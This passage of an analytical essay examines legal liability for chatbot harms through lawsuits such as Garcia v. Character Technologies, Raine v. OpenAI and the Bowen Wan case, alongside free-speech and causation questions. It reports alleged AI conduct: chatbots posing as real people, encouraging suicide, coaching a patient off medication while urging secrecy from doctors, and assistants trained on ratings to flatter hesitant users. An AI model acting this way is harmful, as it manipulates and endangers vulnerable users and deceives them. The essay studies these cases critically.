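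|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act ban | A manipulative technique that seriously distorts decisions and makes significant harm likely | The state | One reply may not have impaired Mara's judgment enough |
| Consumer law | A practice likely to mislead customers | Often the state, sometimes customers | The reply was about a friend's restaurant, not something the company was selling |
| Negligence | Carelessness that caused the loss | Mara | Her loss was purely financial |
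| Product liability | A defect or missing warning that caused the harm | Mara | Her loss was purely financial |

The law may recognize a claim for a lost life but not for Mara's lost savings, even though a philosopher can treat the two as the same kind of problem, differing only in seriousness. This legal difference helps explain why the best-known lawsuits against chatbot companies concern deaths.

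### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. She alleged that he had become addicted to the company's Character.AI app, where he talked with a chatbot playing a fictional character. She also alleged the app manipulated users, partly by misrepresenting itself as a real person.

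The defendants asked Judge Anne Conway, of the federal court in Orlando, Florida, to dismiss the case. At that stage a judge assumes the allegations are true and decides only whether they would support a legal claim. In May 2025, Conway allowed most of the claims to continue.

On the legal question of duty, the judge wrote that by releasing the app to the public, the defendants "created a foreseeable risk of harm" that they were in a position to control. Garcia didn't have to show that anyone wanted her son to die. She could also pursue a failure-to-warn claim, because she said she would have kept him off the app if she had known its dangers. Eric Goldman's blog post *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* goes through the ruling claim by claim.

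Conway treated the app as a product to the extent that the claims concerned defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app", as quoted in Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. The alleged defects included the lack of age checks and of ways to report problems. She accepted for the moment that the harmful conversations had been possible only because of such defects. But she didn't decide whether the app had caused the death or assign any share of the fault to the boy or his mother.

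Conway also let the case against Google continue, partly because Google had allegedly helped build the underlying model and integrate it into the app. If other courts followed her, the developer of Mara's assistant might be liable for harm done through someone else's budgeting app. Goldman worries that this would discourage companies from letting others build on their models.

In 2021, before the app existed as a separate business, Google employees had warned that users might "ascribe too much meaning" to a language model's text. Conway thought this warning supported a plausible allegation that Google knew the product was defective. Goldman replies that she couldn't yet consider what the companies had done about the warning. His objection is fair, because although an early warning is good evidence that a company foresaw a problem, it does little to show that the problem remained years later.

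In July 2025, Conway refused to certify an immediate appeal. Garcia later settled with Character.AI and Google, according to Último Segundo's *Família processa OpenAI após IA mandar jovem parar tratamento* (2026), an article about another case. So no jury decided whether the app was defective or caused the death. Other judges may find Conway's reasoning persuasive, but they don't have to follow it.

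### Raine v. OpenAI and the misuse defence

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI in California that August. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged Adam and that his death was "the predictable result of deliberate design choices". According to the complaint, as reported in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, the company's monitoring system flagged more than 200 of Adam's mentions of suicide. If so, the company could have acted on a danger its system had detected.

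OpenAI denied responsibility for Adam Raine's death in its November 2025 answer to his family's complaint. It argued that his death may have resulted from, among other things, "misuse" or "unforeseeable use" of ChatGPT, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Court Filing Cites Adam Raine’s ChatGPT Rule Violations as Potential Cause*. The terms of use required him to follow policies against using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm. OpenAI also said that ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, according to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025).

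The terms-of-use defence seems weak. A company can't make a danger unforeseeable by forbidding it, and the policy suggests that OpenAI had foreseen this one. *OpenAI claims teen circumvented safety features before suicide that ChatGPT helped plan* quotes the family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, as saying that OpenAI is blaming Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act". Someone in a crisis is also less able than other users to follow a rule in a contract.

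The referrals to crisis resources are better evidence for OpenAI, because they show that it had built some protection and that the protection often worked. But they don't settle whether the rest of the conversations undid it. A company can still be careless if its chatbot gives a vulnerable user many warnings and then helps the user toward harm. Judging whether that happened here requires the full chat logs, which OpenAI filed under seal.

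OpenAI also says Adam had a history of depression and suicidal thoughts before he used ChatGPT. This is relevant to causation, because he might have died anyway. But it is a poor argument about duty, because any company with hundreds of millions of users can expect some of them to be depressed.

The complaint and the answer set out what each side wants a court to find. They leave open whether OpenAI owed Adam a duty, whether ChatGPT is a product, whether it caused his death, and whether breaking the terms of use counts as fault on his part.

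### When a user harms other people

In several suits, the injured people never used the chatbot. Survivors of a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University and victims' families have sued OpenAI, and one claimant alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the attack. OpenAI replies that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. It also argues that ChatGPT isn't a product and that chatbots aren't liable when someone uses factual information to commit a crime, according to Field's (2026) *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*.

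The victims, like Mara's sister, did nothing careless, so their own conduct can't reduce their claims. Their difficulty is that the gunman chose to act, and courts are often reluctant to hold someone liable for another person's deliberate crime, especially if it was hard to foresee. Blomberg's example of Stringer, who arranges for Omar to commit a murder, suggests that a free choice doesn't always excuse whoever prompted it. But Stringer knew what Omar would do, whereas OpenAI says it didn't know what the gunman planned. In late November 2026, the company was still asking the court to dismiss the amended suits.

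Another group of cases concerns a user who killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. OpenAI had closed the user's account in June 2025 for breaking its policies on violent content but hadn't told the police, because it didn't think the messages showed an imminent and credible risk. The user later opened a second account. The province, a school district and private claimants are suing OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman.

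A failure to call the police isn't manipulation. But Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley identified another central issue in the California cases she is hearing: how ChatGPT responded to a user who said she was a minor and had mental health problems. On 3 December 2026, she ordered OpenAI to make most of the conversations public, according to Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026). She left duty, causation and product status for later.

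### The death of Bowen Wan

On 27 October 2026, the parents of Bowen Wan sued OpenAI and Altman in San Francisco. Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer with epilepsy, died in February after stopping her medication. Her parents allege that ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, planned how she should stop without a doctor's approval, dismissed her symptoms and advised her to hide the plan from her doctors. They allege that this was practising medicine without a licence.

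The parents also rely on OpenAI's Model Spec, which treats the refusal to reproduce copyrighted text as a firm rule that users can't override but gives less authority to its guidance against regulated medical advice. They argue that OpenAI therefore knew how to build the protection their daughter needed, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*. The comparison is good evidence that a safer design was possible, but weaker evidence that the existing design was unreasonable, because a complete ban on medication advice would also stop ChatGPT from explaining a leaflet or telling someone not to skip a dose.

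OpenAI called the case "incredibly heartbreaking" and said that newer models are better at recognising when someone needs urgent help. It removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT the day after Wan's estimated death, but it had announced the retirement on 29 January, so the timing isn't evidence that it was reacting to her case.

Wan's own conduct will be hard to judge. She had her own reasons for wanting to stop the medication, which she feared was affecting her speech in job interviews, and she refused a blood test that might have revealed the change. An ordinary patient who did this would bear some responsibility. But her parents allege that ChatGPT praised the refusal and encouraged the secrecy. If they are right, ChatGPT contributed to the conduct that OpenAI might cite against her.

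When the suit was first reported, OpenAI hadn't answered it in court. The claim is now part of a coordinated group of product liability cases about GPT-4o. The filing doesn't settle questions of duty, product status, causation or Wan's share of the fault.

### Proving that the chatbot made the difference

Wan's parents have to prove that stopping the medication caused her death and that ChatGPT caused her decision to stop. On the first link, the medical examiner gave the cause as sudden unexpected death in epilepsy and found a low level of the drug, but neither finding establishes that OpenAI is legally responsible, as IBTimes UK's *Woman, 31, Tragically Passes After ChatGPT Allegedly Assures Her* points out. On the second, her parents have much more evidence than Mara would. The New York Times reviewed the messages and found that Wan expressed concerns about the plan to stop at least 158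 times, as reported in Mint's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over GPT-4o’s alleged role in woman’s death* (2026). Each time, a different reply might have changed her mind. OpenAI could answer that someone who went ahead despite so many doubts was determined to stop taking the drug.

In an American civil case, a claimant usually has to show that her account is more likely than not to be true, a probability above 50%. Averages from experiments may be above or below that threshold. In the study by Cheng and colleagues, about half of the people who read flattery and then neither apologised nor admitted fault seem to have held back because of it. If we knew nothing else about one of those people, the probability that flattery was the cause would be about 50%, which is just too low.

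Suppose 100 investors each lose $40,000 after an assistant reassures them, and experiments show that the reassurance changed 49 of their decisions, though nobody can tell which. The probability that it changed any given investor's decision is 49%, so on this evidence alone all 100 would lose in court, although the assistant caused $1.96 million of losses. If it had changed 51 decisions, all 100 could win, and the company would owe $4 million for $2.04 million of losses, before any reduction for the investors' own fault. Some courts avoid this all-or-nothing result in medical cases by compensating patients for a lost chance of recovery. A similar rule would give each investor in the first example 49% of their loss.

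Judges usually want evidence about the particular person. Chat logs are unusually good evidence because they may record, within a few minutes, a person's doubts, the assistant's reply and what she decided next. If a log shows that an investor was about to ask for a company's accounts and the assistant discouraged her, she could have a strong case even if most investors wouldn't.

### Free speech

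The defendants' most far-reaching argument is that a chatbot's words are speech. The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to restrict speech, including through court-awarded damages. AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct* quotes Character Technologies' argument that courts have consistently dismissed suits over "allegedly harmful speech", even when that speech allegedly caused a minor's suicide.

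*Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons*, decided by a federal appeals court in 1991, shows how strong this argument can be. Two people relied on an encyclopedia of mushrooms to choose which ones to eat, became severely ill and needed liver transplants. The judges held that the ideas in a book aren't a product for purposes of strict liability, and that the publisher had no duty to check the book's accuracy. They worried that liability might make authors afraid to share ideas. A chatbot company could argue that if the publisher didn't have to pay for those injuries, the company shouldn't have to pay Mara for trusting an opinion about a restaurant.

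The judges in *Winter* treated aeronautical charts differently from books because pilots use charts as technical tools, more like a compass than a book about how to use one. An assistant resembles both, since it writes sentences but also uses one person's circumstances to produce an answer for her to act on. The publisher in *Winter* also hadn't written the book, whereas a chatbot company trains the system that writes the replies. These differences are good reasons not to apply *Winter* automatically, but they don't show that Mara's assistant should be treated as a technical tool.

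In the Garcia case, Judge Conway wrote that she was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbot's output was speech "at this stage". She thought the defendants hadn't explained why words strung together by a language model are speech, but she let Character Technologies assert its users' right to receive speech. Goldman thinks strings of words are obviously speech, and that the real question is who the speaker is. The free-speech organisation FIRE warns in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) that without constitutional protection the government would have "almost limitless power" over what AI systems may tell people.

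Garcia argued that AI output isn't speech unless it reflects a human intention to communicate a message, according to the National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case*. To avoid blame, a company may want to emphasise that nobody there meant to tell Mara the investment was sound. But under Garcia's argument, the more convincing this is, the harder it becomes for the company to claim the reply as its own expression. The company can partly avoid this problem by relying on users' right to receive information, because a reader can value a text whoever or whatever wrote it.

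Conway's distinction between defects in the app and ideas within it is another answer to the free-speech argument. Goldman calls it "nonsensical" because design choices are also expressive and nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what it does. He seems too harsh about some features, since a missing button for reporting problems is a defect whatever the chatbot says. But his objection is strong in version B, where the alleged defect is that the assistant reassures hesitant people too much. Nobody could identify that defect without reading the replies and judging whether the reassurance was justified.

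Mara's best response would be that she objects to how training on ratings changed the assistant's behaviour, rather than to any opinion it gave. The training made it more confident with hesitant users regardless of the facts, and the company could have changed this without banning any view about restaurants. A judge might still regard the order to change it as a restriction on speech. But courts have long allowed liability for fraud and for some careless professional advice, so it can't be a complete defence that the harm came through words.

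### Agency without personhood

Some legal claims do require intent, and in version B no human had the required intent. Gervais and Nay propose that courts could sometimes treat an AI system's conduct as intentional without deciding that the system has a mind or giving it rights.

On one view, the law has always judged intent by more than a person's actual state of mind. In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), a man signed an agreement to sell his farm and later said he was joking. The court enforced the agreement because his words and conduct had reasonably seemed serious. Courts also convict corporations, which have no minds. Software can form a binding contract without a human reviewing it, because somebody decided to use the software for that purpose.

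Gervais and Nay treat an AI system's legal status separately from who answers for its conduct and how to govern it. In their view, the system's conduct should count as that of identifiable humans or companies, through existing rules such as those that make employers answer for their employees, and the system itself shouldn't become a legal person. They propose factors for deciding when a court should treat the conduct as intentional for a particular purpose. They also ran two experiments on whether AI agents keep pursuing a goal through repeated failures and whether they invent negotiating strategies that nobody programmed.

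This kind of attribution could help Mara even if nobody treated the assistant's conduct as intentional. If the company answered for the assistant as it would for an employee, she could ask whether a reasonable adviser would have called the investment sound without seeing the accounts, and she wouldn't have to show that anyone had trained the assistant carelessly. In version A, the company would have made the same careless statement, but it wouldn't have caused her loss because the reassurance didn't sway her.

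It would be harder to show that the assistant acted intentionally. A court would need evidence that it changed its approach when reassurance didn't work, because a fixed habit of reassuring hesitant people isn't the same as persisting toward a goal after failures. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, whom Gervais and Nay cite, describe AI programs as risky agents without intentions, and point out that the law can hold such actors to a standard of reasonable behaviour instead. That standard seems simpler for version B, because Mara is complaining that the reply was careless, and a finding of intent would add little except perhaps heavier damages.

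A company might object to paying for its chatbot's bad advice after taking every reasonable precaution, but employers already pay when a well-trained employee is careless. An employee, however, can usually explain herself to a court, and judges know roughly what to expect of a reasonable person in her job but have less idea what standard to apply to a chatbot.

### What the law settles by rule

Influence can be legally wrongful even if nobody intended it, an important point on which the law matches the views of Klenk, Barnhill and Wood. But most of the lawsuits support Gibert's approach at least as well, because the claimants rely on duties to take care, to warn and not to mislead, which a court can apply without deciding whether the chatbot manipulated anyone. Judges also ask whether a company could have foreseen the kind of harm that occurred, which is close to the usual philosophical test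 for blaming someone who didn't know what would happen.

The law treats outcome luck differently for different purposes. The careless companies Alder and Birch trained identical assistants, but only Alder's user lost her savings. Only Alder could have to pay damages, because Birch harmed nobody. Under the AI Act, a regulator could in principle fine both companies if their assistants were reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A philosopher unsure whether the companies are equally to blame could still support both rules, because damages compensate for losses while fines are meant to prevent them.

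American law also doesn't allow an AI system to bear part of the fault, so courts have to divide the whole loss among people and companies, even if many jurors would like to blame the machine. This avoids assigning a share of the damages to something that can't pay, but it doesn't mean the remaining parties did anything worse.

Garcia's suit settled without a verdict on whether the app was defective or who was at fault for her son's death. If Kiener's view is right, the people who built the app could still owe her an explanation, so money alone may not be enough.
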